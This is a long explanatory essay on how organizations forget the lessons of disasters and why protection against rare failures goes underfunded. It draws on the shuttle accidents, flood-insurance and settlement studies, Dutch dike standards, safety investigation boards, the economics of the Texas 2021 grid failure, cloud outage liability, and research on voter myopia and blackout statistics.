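Lessons can also fade while the same people stay in their jobs. Voluntary advice lapses, as the 1990 winterization advice did in Texas. Maintenance is easy to cut in a quiet year because postponing an inspection saves money immediately and usually does no visible harm. A long safe period can make a precaution look excessive, even if the precaution is what prevented accidents.

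Organizations make a related mistake when a system repeatedly survives a fault that its designers never meant it to tolerate. Engineers are alarmed at first, but after many recurrences they may regard the fault as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger.

### Two space shuttles

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights, but managers had come to accept the damage because the shuttle had returned safely each time. The evening before the launch, managers at the booster's manufacturer overruled their own engineers, who had wanted to wait for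 warmer weather.

NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and it held on all 110 later launches. The presidential commission on the accident had also asked for an independent safety organization. NASA created a safety office at its headquarters, but the shuttle program still funded much of the work meant to check it. During the 1990s the program's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003).

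On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, and another seven people died. NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on many flights, and staff had gradually come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank had hit one of Atlantis' boosters. Atlantis completed its mission, and managers let two more shuttles launch, the second of them Columbia, before anyone had corrected the fault.

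Within months, the inquiry's investigators had reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They concluded that NASA had never corrected the organizational causes of the Challenger accident.

The hardware repair lasted through the 87 successful missions NASA flew between the two accidents, but NASA lost the lesson that survival does not prove safety. Whether NASA "forgot" this lesson is debatable, because the board's criticism of the safety office suggests that NASA had only partly adopted the organizational reform in the first place.

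### A formula for forgetting

Economists who study factories have a standard model of how knowledge decays. They treat an organization's experience as a stock that shrinks a little in each period and grows with new work:

*stock this month = retained fraction × stock last month + new experience*

If a company retains 96 percent of its experience each month and gains no more, a stock of 100 units falls to 96 after one month, about 92 after two and 61 after a year. After five years fewer than 9 units remain. To keep the stock at 100, the company has to add 4 units every month.

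In 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard estimated a similar rate from Lockheed's production records for the L-1011 airliner. At first, each aircraft took less labor than the ones before it, as expected of a workforce gaining experience. After Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, the labor per aircraft rose again. A model in which the workforce learns but never forgets cannot explain the increase.

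Other economists doubt that organizations forget so fast. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kleiner and colleagues also studied aircraft manufacturing and argued that, with more detailed data and a fuller model of production, simpler explanations can account for productivity losses that earlier researchers attributed to forgetting. If they are right, an annual loss of 39 percent is too high even for an aircraft factory.

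The figure is also a doubtful guide to what happens after disasters. Aircraft workers use their skills every day, and managers can see any loss in the next month's labor hours. A power plant may not need its freeze protection for 20 years, and its accounts won't show that the crew has forgotten how to check it. For that reason, disaster lessons should disappear faster. But many of them take a physical or legal form, such as the third O-ring NASA added after Challenger, and stay in place when the workers who remember the disaster leave.

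Protection also tends to disappear in sudden steps. A heating cable works until somebody unplugs it for the summer, and then it provides no protection. A smooth rate of decay could therefore describe the average of a thousand plants quite well without accurately describing any one of them.

### Rockets and swings of attention

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit and compared how each one's past failures and past successes affected its later launches. More past failures made a later launch more likely to succeed. Organizations learned more from failure than from success, and they forgot what they learned from failure more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned. The University of Colorado Denver's press release on the study, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than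 success* (2010), said that organizations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run.

That is good evidence for the weak form of the claim that disasters lead to improvement, but launches are an unusual case. Launch failures are high-profile and hard to conceal, according to the same press release. An organization that loses a rocket also usually has to fly again soon, so its engineers get to use what they learned. And a count of launches would include the 2002 Atlantis flight as a success, although that flight gave NASA its most useful warning before the loss of Columbia.

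Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed and tested a model in which a serious error pushes a company's managers toward safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. The company later drifts back, and another serious error can restart the cycle. On this account, forgetting is partly a matter of competing priorities, and it can happen even if everyone who remembers the accident still works at the company.

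### What people do after floods

Floods provide a larger set of cases because they hit many communities at different times. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined nationwide records of large regional US floods and flood insurance policies. The number of policies in a flooded community jumped in the year after the flood, then declined steadily to its original level. The increase stayed statistically significant for nine years, according to Insurance Business' *Plugging the flood insurance protection gap with behavioral economics*.

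Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but received the same television stations as those that had. Insurance there rose a third as much, which suggests that people responded to news of floods as well as to floods in their own communities.

The best evidence of forgetting is that insurance purchases return to their pre-flood level. A homeowner who knows of one flood in the past 50 years might estimate the risk at 2 percent a year. A new flood makes it two in 51 years, or 3.9 percent. After nine more dry years it is two in 60, or 3.3 percent, so a homeowner who remembered the whole record would still have more reason to buy insurance than before the flood. Gallagher found that the pattern best fitted a model in which people forget past floods or have incomplete information about them. Incomplete information can work like staff turnover, since a family that moves to a town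 after a flood may never hear about it.

Gallagher (2014) pointed out that homeowners still seem to have trouble using evidence from many years ago, even though official maps summarize the flood risk in detail.

In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) examined where people founded 1,293 settlements in what is now the Czech Republic over nine centuries that included seven extreme floods. For about a generation after each flood, people built new settlements in safer places. In the second generation, they built closer to the river again. The researchers concluded that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses.

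People may have built near the river for other reasons, such as fishing, mills and trade, or because the safest sites were already taken. But a shortage of safe sites would have pushed new settlements steadily closer to the water over the centuries, and would not explain why they moved away again after floods.

### Whether worse failures stay in memory longer

These studies differ on whether severe failures have longer-lasting effects. Madsen and Desai's results suggest that they can, because knowledge from failed launches lasted longer than knowledge from successful ones and the magnitude of a failure mattered. Haunschild and colleagues found that serious errors start a period of learning that tends to reverse. Gallagher's study and the one by Fanta and colleagues covered only large floods, so they could not compare them with small ones, but they show that even an extreme event can lose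 its influence within a decade or within two generations.

The studies also measured very different things, from successful launches to the distance between a village and a river. How often people get to use a lesson may explain more of the difference than severity does. Rocket engineers apply what they learned from a failure on the next launch, which may be only months away, while a household may not face another flood for decades. If frequency does matter more, the lessons most likely to be forgotten are those from rare disasters, which also do the most damage.

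### Dutch dikes and regular drills

The Netherlands has tried to set flood protection standards that don't depend on people remembering a flood. On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm surge broke through dikes in the southwest, and more than 1,800 people died. A government-appointed committee of experts recommended that the sea defenses of the most populous region withstand a surge expected on average once in 10,000 years. The chance of a higher surge during an 80-year lifetime would be less than 1 percent.

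Engineers spent the next four decades building dams, dikes and storm barriers. A 1996 law made the safety standards legally binding and required dike authorities to test the dikes against them every five years. Parliament has since revised the law, and the standards that took effect in 2017 set a permitted probability of flooding for each stretch of dike. Each stretch must be assessed every 12 years and must meet its standard by 2050.

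The third Dutch national assessment, in 2011, found that about a third of the flood defenses fell short. This doesn't necessarily mean the country had forgotten the lessons of the 1953 flood. Engineers found the weak dikes this time by measuring them, whereas in 1953 the flood exposed them. Some dikes that failed the assessment may not have deteriorated, because knowledge of how dikes collapse had improved. The assessments then gave the government a list of dikes to strengthen.

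If Dutch officials neglect an assessment, the duty to meet the standard remains, but the planned American nuclear regulations would expire unless extended.

The Dutch record is limited evidence of lasting hardening. The southwest coast has not had another surge as high as that of 1953 to test its defenses. The Netherlands also has an unusually strong reason to remember, because about a quarter of its land lies below sea level. A region that floods once a century would find it harder to keep paying for flood defenses.

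Drills can keep knowledge from fading without a disaster, because they count as new experience in the economists' formula. If a control room crew retained 96 percent of its skill each month, it would have about 61 percent left just before each drill if drills were yearly, and about 88 percent if they were held every three months. But crews retain only what they practice, and most of the trouble in Spain's 2025 restart came in steps that nobody had rehearsed.

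### Permanent investigators

An inquiry set up for one disaster disbands after it reports, but a permanent investigating body can check years later what happened to its advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, does this regularly.

In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the Federal Aviation Administration had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to keep them apart from airplanes, and had failed to act on recommendations to move the helicopters. The board also said that ADS-B, which lets aircraft broadcast their positions to one another, would have prevented the collision. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the House and Senate were still negotiating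 a bill in July 2026. The Senate had unanimously passed one in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House, which passed a different bill in April by 396 to 10. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly pressed the two chambers to finish. The board cannot order anyone to adopt its advice, but it can keep the subject in the news after most reporters have stopped covering it.

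Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in 1990 and modeled it on the NTSB. The CSB has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees. According to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026), it has made more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them. The White House wants to close it, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, already do the same work. But Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, said those agencies mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules, while the CSB looks for causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or poor maintenance.

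President Trump has repeatedly proposed cutting the Chemical Safety Board's funding to zero, starting in his first term, and Congress has refused each time. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, reports that Congress rejected a plan to close the board by October 2025 and that the president's 2027 budget proposed closure again. On May 26, 2026, a tank failure at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people, and the board opened an investigation within a day. Less than two weeks later, a House committee was considering cutting the board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The committee instead approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding*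 (2026), though the full Congress and the president still had to agree.

The CSB has survived in a weakened state. Its budget has not risen since 2023 despite inflation, and a member of Congress quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’* said in May that three seats on its board were vacant. It still follows up on old cases. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* reports that in October 2026 the agency complained that an Ohio resin maker had not substantively answered five recommendations it issued in 2023, after an explosion killed a worker. The company had pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges a month earlier.

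In November the CSB returned to three chemical fires from 2019, in which workers could not safely reach the valves that would have stopped the flow of fuel, and urged plants to install equipment that closes such valves remotely. Processing Magazine's *CSB urges chemical plants to expand remote isolation equipment use* reports a CSB official's view that companies had not consistently followed existing industry guidance, and that standards and federal rules should require the equipment. A permanent investigator can therefore repeat a lesson for years without getting companies to apply it.

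The Cyber Safety Review Board had less protection. It was created in February 2022 under an executive order from President Biden to bring officials and private experts together to review major cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk. In late 2024 it began investigating how Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China, had hacked nine American telecommunications companies. On January 20, 2025, acting Secretary of Homeland Security Benjamin Huffman dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

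In The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, the former Homeland Security official Brian Harrell defended the dismissal, saying that most such committees are political. Mark Montgomery, who had directed a congressional commission on cybersecurity, objected to any delay to the Salt Typhoon inquiry. Four months later, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2025), senators asked the department to restore the board and said that the uncertainty had undermined the country's cyber defenses.

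The two boards fared differently probably in large part because of their legal basis. Congress created the CSB by law and has kept funding it, so the president has not been able to close it alone. A single memo was enough to remove every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

Members of Congress were still proposing replacements for the cyber board almost two years after the dismissal. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for an independent board to investigate cyberattacks by AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board would have five Senate-confirmed members and the power to subpoena witnesses. It would also examine near misses, the kind of event NASA passed over when foam hit Atlantis. On November 18, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced a bill for a board to review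 major cyber incidents of all kinds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, this board would sit inside the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and have no enforcement power, and each investigation would need a majority vote of its members.

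## Who pays for hardening and why too little is bought

Companies skip some repairs for reasons other than forgetting. A company may know exactly which pipe will freeze and still leave it uninsulated, because it would have to pay for the insulation, while other people would bear most of the loss from a blackout.

When a power plant freezes, its owner loses the revenue from the electricity it would have sold. Customers lose heat, working hours and food, and some of them die. Customers can rarely recover damages from the owner. The Texas Supreme Court held in June 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields it from most lawsuits over the 2021 freeze. That December, a state appeals court in Houston held that power plant owners owe retail customers no duty to keep the electricity flowing.

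### Reliability that everyone shares

In *Reliability and Competitive Electricity Markets*, Joskow and Tirole (2004) asked when competition would produce the right amount of reliability. Economists use "value of lost load" to mean what a megawatt-hour would have been worth to customers who wanted it but did not get it. If the wholesale price rises to that value during a shortage, a plant that keeps running earns as much per megawatt-hour as customers would otherwise have lost. Under some further conditions, competition then leads to the best investment possible, given that most customers cannot respond to hourly prices. Joskow and Tirole call these assumptions "very strong" and examined what happens when two of them fail.

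The first is that prices rise high enough. Regulators usually cap wholesale prices to stop generators from exploiting shortages. Joskow and Tirole thought the caps then used in the United States, $1,000 per megawatt-hour or less, were well below the value of lost load in some hours. A cap reduces what generators earn for being available. Customers could in principle make up the difference, but none has a reason to volunteer, because everyone on the grid would share the benefit.

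The second is that a shortage leaves the rest of the grid working. During rolling blackouts, every plant still running is extremely valuable, but in a complete collapse a working plant is almost worthless because it has nowhere to send its power. Joskow and Tirole illustrate the difference with two business failures. When a mattress maker fails, its competitors may gain customers, but a farmer whose cows have mad cow disease can ruin the market for every other farmer.

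One model of why too little is bought uses a grid's reserve margin, the capacity scheduled beyond what customers need. Suppose customers need 100 MW and the grid operator schedules 110 MW of plants. The grid collapses if less than about 91 percent of that capacity works. A larger reserve lowers the risk for everybody, but a retail supplier with 2 percent of the customers would pay the whole cost of any extra reserve it bought, while its customers would get only 2 percent of the benefit. The market therefore provides too little reserve, and the operator has to make every supplier buy a share.

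This argument is theoretical, with no data on the size of the shortfall. It also applies only partly to freeze protection, because a plant that keeps running in the cold earns money from the power it sells while also helping to keep the grid stable. But the benefit to the grid can be very large. ERCOT was minutes from a possible collapse in 2021, and any plant that stayed on that night protected customers who had never paid its owner.

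Similar reasoning applies to fuel. Many gas-fired plants rely on contracts that let the pipeline company interrupt delivery, as S&P Global (2021) reports, whereas most gas utilities that supply homes do not. A guaranteed supply normally costs more, and in a mild winter the plant runs just as well without it.

Discounting further reduces the value a company places on preventing rare events. A saving of $1 million ten years from now is worth about $740,000 today at an interest rate of 3 percent and about $390,000 at 10 percent, so an investor who wants a 10 percent return values distant protection about half as much as a government that borrows at 3 percent. Bankruptcy also limits the owners' losses. If a company worth $50 million caused $200 million of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $50 million, even if a court held the company liable for all of it.

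### The sums for one power plant

In *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, Golding, Kumar and Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated how much Texas should be willing to spend to avoid a repeat of the 2021 blackouts. They multiplied 70.5 hours of load shedding by an average of about 14,000 MW to get 987,000 megawatt-hours of lost electricity. Valuing each megawatt-hour at $6,733 for firms and $117.60 for households gave a total loss of $4.3 billion. Since Texas has temperatures below zero Fahrenheit about once a decade, they concluded that protection is worth buying if it costs no more than $430 million a year.

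The measures they priced fit within that limit. Equipping all 162 gas-fired plants would cost up to $95 million, mostly a one-time expense, and winterizing new oil and gas wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year. But the comparison assumes that the measures would prevent the whole outage. If they prevented half of it, the limit would be $215 million, and the higher estimate for wells alone would nearly reach it.

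A similar calculation for a single plant shows how the answer depends on who is counting:

*yearly benefit = chance of a freeze × fall in the chance of failure × output × hours × value per megawatt-hour*

If a freeze causes 70.5 hours of shortage once every ten years, and winterization makes a 500 MW gas plant 20 percentage points less likely to be out of action then, the plant delivers an average of 705 more megawatt-hours a year (0.1 × 0.2 × 500 × 70.5). The highest equipment cost that Golding and colleagues used works out at about $590,000 per plant. Spreading that over ten years without interest and adding about $40,000 a year for upkeep brings the cost to roughly $100,000 a year. The 20 points, the upkeep and the ordinary power price of $40 are assumptions for illustration.

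| Who is counting | Value per megawatt-hour | Yearly benefit | Worth $100,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers, at the average implied by Golding and colleagues | $4,360 | $3.1 million | Yes |
| Households only, at their figure | $117.60 | $83,000 | No |
| All customers, at the value Texas regulators adopted for planning in 2024 | $35,000 | $24.7 million | Yes |
| Owner, at an ordinary power price | $40 | $28,000 | No |
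| Owner, at the price cap in force from 2022 | $5,000 | $3.5 million | Yes |
| Owner, at the February 2021 price | $9,000 | $6.3 million | Yes |

For customers as a whole, the investment is worthwhile even if such a freeze comes only once in 300 years. It isn't worthwhile if the gas supply stops anyway, because a heated plant can't generate power without fuel. It also isn't worthwhile if lost power is valued at the household figure of 11.76 cents per kilowatt-hour, but that figure is the weakest in the analysis. It is about what Texas families ordinarily paid for electricity, and power is worth far more than that in a freezing house. The $4.3 billion also leaves out deaths. At the roughly $11 million per life that US agencies use in such calculations, the 246 deaths in the state's count would add about $2.7 billion.

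Whether winterizing is worth it to the owner depends on how long prices stay high. An owner who expects the $5,000 price for one hour of the freeze and $40 for the rest would gain about $78,000 a year, less than the cost. With two hours at the cap, the gain is about $127,000. (These figures are revenue before subtracting fuel, which was very expensive in February 2021.) Each owner's gain also depends on what the others do. If nearly all of them winterized, the shortage and the high price would disappear, leaving each owner with a gain close to the one in the $40 row.

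Some kinds of hardening pass a cost-benefit test less easily. Blades with factory-installed heating can cost $400,000 per wind turbine. If a turbine would have averaged 0.75 MW through the freeze without icing, and heating saved all of that output, the yearly benefit to customers would be about $23,000. Over 20 years, the blades would cost $20,000 a year without interest, or about $32,000 a year at 5 percent interest. Golding and colleagues suggest cheaper measures, such as better coatings and cold-weather lubricants.

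### The case against more hardening

Defenders of the Texas market can point to the $9,000 price in the bottom row of the table, which gave owners a strong reason to keep their plants running. Owners whose plants failed could also lose heavily. In April 2021, Vistra, the state's largest generating company, put its losses from the storm at about $1.6 billion, partly because it had to buy power and fuel at extreme prices. Losses that large should give owners some reason to harden their plants even without a new rule.

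But according to the Dallas Fed, competition had helped lower electricity prices in Texas while drawing little attention to insulation against rare cold, which no mandate required. Owners may have expected high prices to last a few hours, not four days. Some companies also profit from the high prices during a failure. The pipeline company Energy Transfer reported a gain of about $2.4 billion from the same storm. The mandate that followed has not fully solved the problem. *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events* (Golding, 2023) notes that some power plants and gas facilities still failed in the cold of December 2022.

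More transmission lines to neighboring states would also help protect Texas. S&P Global cites a renewable energy group's estimate that each additional 1,000 MW of transmission capacity to the Tennessee Valley Authority would have saved Texas consumers nearly $1 billion during the storm. Owners of Texas power plants have little reason to campaign for such lines, because imports would lower the prices they receive during a shortage.

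Utilities with regulated prices may instead invest too much. Regulators let them earn a return on the capital they invest, so a utility that can borrow at 7 percent and earn 10 percent has a reason to build more than customers need. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. In Australia, for example, Queensland and New South Wales tightened their reliability standards after power failures in the early 2000s, and network companies spent heavily to meet them. In 2018 the country's competition regulator concluded that overinvestment in networks had been a major cause of high electricity bills, so hardening built after an outage can last and still not be worth the money.

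However, a return on capital does not guarantee that a utility will winterize. The utilities that cut off customers in the Southeast in December 2022 mostly had regulated prices or public owners. A regulated company profits from building a new power plant, but it earns no return on running expenses, and checking heating cables every autumn is largely a running expense. Such a utility could therefore build more plants than it needs and still neglect cheap maintenance.

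Evidence on flood and storm protection also varies widely. In one study collected in *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021), a $261 million dune system saved the government $46 million after Hurricane Sandy, or about 18 cents per dollar spent. Residents of New Orleans valued a $10 billion levee against the strongest hurricanes at only $118 million. Engineering studies find savings of up to $7 per dollar spent, and studies of US federal programs find between $1.15 and $7. The dune figure covers one storm and one kind of saving, so it may understate the dunes' lifetime value. Still, given this range, the severity of a disaster is not enough reason to assume that a proposed fix will pay for itself.

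### Who paid in Texas, Spain and the cloud

Texas customers paid for the 2021 failure through their bills. Gas utilities and electricity retailers had bought supplies at extreme prices, and passing on the whole cost at once would have produced enormous bills. The legislature let them spread the cost through bonds, which customers repay through charges over up to about 30 years. The bonds included $3.5 billion for gas utilities, $2.1 billion for extraordinary electricity charges and $800 million for bills that companies had left unpaid in ERCOT's market. The cooperative Brazos Electric filed for bankruptcy on March 1, 2021, after ERCOT billed it about $2 billion.

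These bonds total $6.4 billion, about 67 times the highest estimate for winterizing every gas-fired plant in the state, and they paid for fuel and power that customers had already used. Quartz's *Is winterizing the Texas electrical grid worth the cost* points out that customers would ultimately have paid for winterization too. That charge would have been much smaller than the one that followed the storm, but no individual customer could choose to pay it instead.

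Since the 2025 blackout, Spanish consumers have paid through their electricity bills for the extra gas-fired plants that Red Eléctrica uses as a precaution. Published estimates put the first-year cost in the hundreds of millions of euros. Everyone on the grid benefits, so charging everyone prevents free-riding. But the charge gives generators no reason to improve their voltage control, because those that fail to control voltage pay no more than those that succeed.

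Joskow and Tirole also warn about grid operators running plants that the market would not have chosen. In their model, this lowers prices when demand is low and eventually displaces plants that are cheaper to run. They did not model voltage, and the Spanish plants provide a service that the market did not yet pay for properly. The warning is still a reason for Spain to replace the arrangement with payments for voltage control.

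Cloud customers bear most of their own losses under contract. AWS's terms for virtual servers give a credit based on the customer's bill, regardless of the customer's losses. The credit is 30 percent of the monthly charge if availability falls below 99 percent but stays at or above 95. A region that was unavailable for 14 and a half hours in a 31-day month would fall in that range, at about 98 percent. A shop paying $10,000 a month for its servers would get $3,000 off a later bill. If it normally sold $20,000 of goods an hour, it would have missed up to $290,000 in sales, although some customers would come back the next day.

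The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 led to a court case over contractual limits on liability. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the update cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, of which insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent. CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3.1 billion. Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights, sued in Georgia for losses of at least $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions of dollars. In May 2025 a judge let Delta pursue most of its case, including a claim of gross negligence, to which such limits often do not apply.

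Suppliers can reasonably defend these limits. A company that sells a modest subscription to thousands of businesses could not survive paying all their losses at once, and it would have to charge careful customers for the risks of careless ones. Some of Delta's losses may also reflect its slow recovery, as CrowdStrike argued. Customers could still punish a supplier by leaving, but CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97 percent of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the months after the outage. Those customers may have been satisfied with the repairs or found switching too much trouble.

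### What voters reward

Governments could correct these private incentives by paying for protection or requiring it, but elected officials have incentives of their own. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes in the vote for the president's party with federal spending in the preceding three years on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time to remove lasting differences between counties, and they also adjusted for national swings.

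Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Presidents spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

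Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next four-year election cycle and $15 over its lifetime. The $15 assumes that interest is 4 percent and that protection loses 6 percent of its effectiveness each year. The $7 is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and governments probably choose the most urgent projects first, so an additional dollar may prevent less damage.

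The finding that voters "seem interested only in the cure" needs qualification. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, not relief that went to local governments. Almost all preparedness money paid for shared projects, and only 0.4 percent went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters dislike preparedness or just respond to direct payments. The study also measured votes for presidents rather than opinions and covered natural disasters, so applying it to power companies or their regulators is an extrapolation.

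*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Prevention kept its lead after respondents read arguments for the other side, and it had majority support even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. The sample was not random, and respondents did not have to pay for the prevention they supported. But the paper also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

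Both studies can be right if voters want prevention but seldom notice when they get it. People can tell who sent them a relief check, but a levee that holds doesn't make the news. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which would give them little reason to publicize prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says prevention spending is unlikely to cause a backlash if it is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of why it is needed.

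Long projects are especially vulnerable to fading attention. According to Healy and Malhotra, Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965 and led to a larger federal effort to improve the levees. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of the city's residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top priority. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall, but it is still steep for a city that had flooded three years earlier.

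Project Impact, a federal program that built local partnerships before disasters struck, provides tentative evidence that visible prevention can win votes. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 percentage points higher in counties with the program than in others. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways.

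## Why fixes tend to match the last failure

Even when somebody will pay for hardening, the money tends to go to whatever broke last. Texas planners used the 2011 freeze as their extreme case, and AWS repaired whichever dependency had just failed. Planners and engineers have good reasons for this, most of which come from how inquiries work.

### What an inquiry can prove

An inquiry usually has to explain one event. Three months after the 2003 blackout, the US-Canadian task force issued an interim report that blamed human error in two control centers. *Issues in Science and Technology* objected that this continued a long tradition of singling out individuals and companies, although the country had about 140 control centers and similar problems were common. The task force's final report did look back at earlier blackouts. However, *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar,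 2009) pointed out that even a careful study of one blackout can hide a trend that appears only in a long series.

A specific cause is also easier to prove than a general weakness. NERC counted something as a cause of the 2003 blackout only if the blackout could not have happened without it. This test kept out speculation, but it also excluded the thin voltage margin around Cleveland. Specific causes make better rules, too, because something like tree clearance is easy to measure, while competent engineers may disagree about whether a grid has enough margin for surprises.

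Protecting against failures in general often costs more than preventing a repeat of the last one. Suppose a city has three power lines that can each carry 100 units, and a tree disables one of them. Trimming the trees is cheap and prevents a repeat. A fourth line would do much more, because the city could then draw up to 300 units, instead of 200, and still withstand the loss of any one line for any reason. But a new line is expensive and looks unnecessary on most days.

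Some general measures are cheap, though. Issues in Science and Technology estimated that putting a sensor every 10 miles along the country's 157,000 miles of transmission lines would cost $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of the estimated yearly cost of blackouts. That would have added 0.004 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour, which was then 10 cents. Operators could use the sensors in almost any emergency, but an inquiry would struggle to justify them from its own evidence because it can't show that the lack of a sensor on a line that never failed caused anything.

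### What narrow repairs achieve

Narrow repairs do remove real causes. In the 20 years after the 2003 blackout, no similar North American cascade began with a tree, and the redesigned joint on the space shuttle's boosters held on every later launch. Enough narrow repairs could also make a whole system safer. If a grid has ten independent weaknesses and each causes one blackout per century, repairing three cuts the expected number from ten to seven. This works as long as engineers remove weaknesses faster than new ones appear.

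Some fixes that followed one failure also protect against many others. Automatic load shedding, which engineers called for after the 1965 blackout, works the same way whether a relay, a wildfire or a cruise ship started the trouble. But it corrects a shortage of generation, not high voltage, as the Iberian blackout of 2025 showed.

### Whether large blackouts have become rarer

If grids had a fixed number of weaknesses, decades of repairs should have made large blackouts rarer. Hines and colleagues tested this using disturbance reports NERC collected from 1984 to 2006. Several companies often reported the same blackout, so the researchers merged 933 reports into 856 events. They focused on events that cut off at least 300 MW of demand or 50,000 customers, the thresholds above which federal rules required a report.

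A growing grid will have larger blackouts even if each customer's risk stays the same. To allow for this, Hines and colleagues rescaled every event to the electricity demand or population of the year 2000. A loss of 300 MW counted as 498 MW if it happened in 1984 and as 279 MW in 2006. This enlarged the old blackouts and shrank the recent ones, which made an improvement easier to find, but they still found none.

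The researchers concluded that the data were good enough to reject a decrease in blackouts but did not establish an increase. The median number of blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 a year afterward. But much of that rise came from the smaller events, which utilities may have begun to report more often as federal interest in reliability grew. The researchers therefore looked separately at losses above 300 MW, which are harder to leave unreported, and excluded those caused by hurricanes, ice storms and other extreme natural events.

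That conclusion is a little too firm. With roughly a dozen such blackouts a year, a fall of a third between the first and second halves of the period would probably have been visible, but year-to-year variation could have hidden a fall of a tenth. The data also end just before NERC's standards became binding in June 2007, so they can't show whether compulsory rules work better than voluntary advice.

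In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016), Carreras, Newman and Dobson examined whether past blackouts affect later ones. They used records from the same years but corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts. Their measure, the Hurst exponent, is 0.5 if there is no connection, higher if bad periods tend to follow bad periods, and lower if quiet periods tend to follow bad ones.

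If each large blackout brought many years of safety, one might expect an exponent below 0.5. For the amount of power lost, the exponent was 0.60 in the eastern grid and 0.46 in the western grid, where Carreras and colleagues considered the evidence weaker. The eastern figure is mild evidence against long-lasting protection, but a gradual change in how many blackouts utilities reported could also have raised it.

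Both teams found that very large blackouts are far more common than standard engineering statistics would predict. In the national data that Hines and colleagues fitted, each doubling of the size threshold leaves only a little less than half as many blackouts above it. A few enormous events therefore dominate the total damage, and the average blackout size varies so much that Carreras and colleagues advise against using it. This is another reason why a decade without a very large blackout is weak evidence of lasting hardening.

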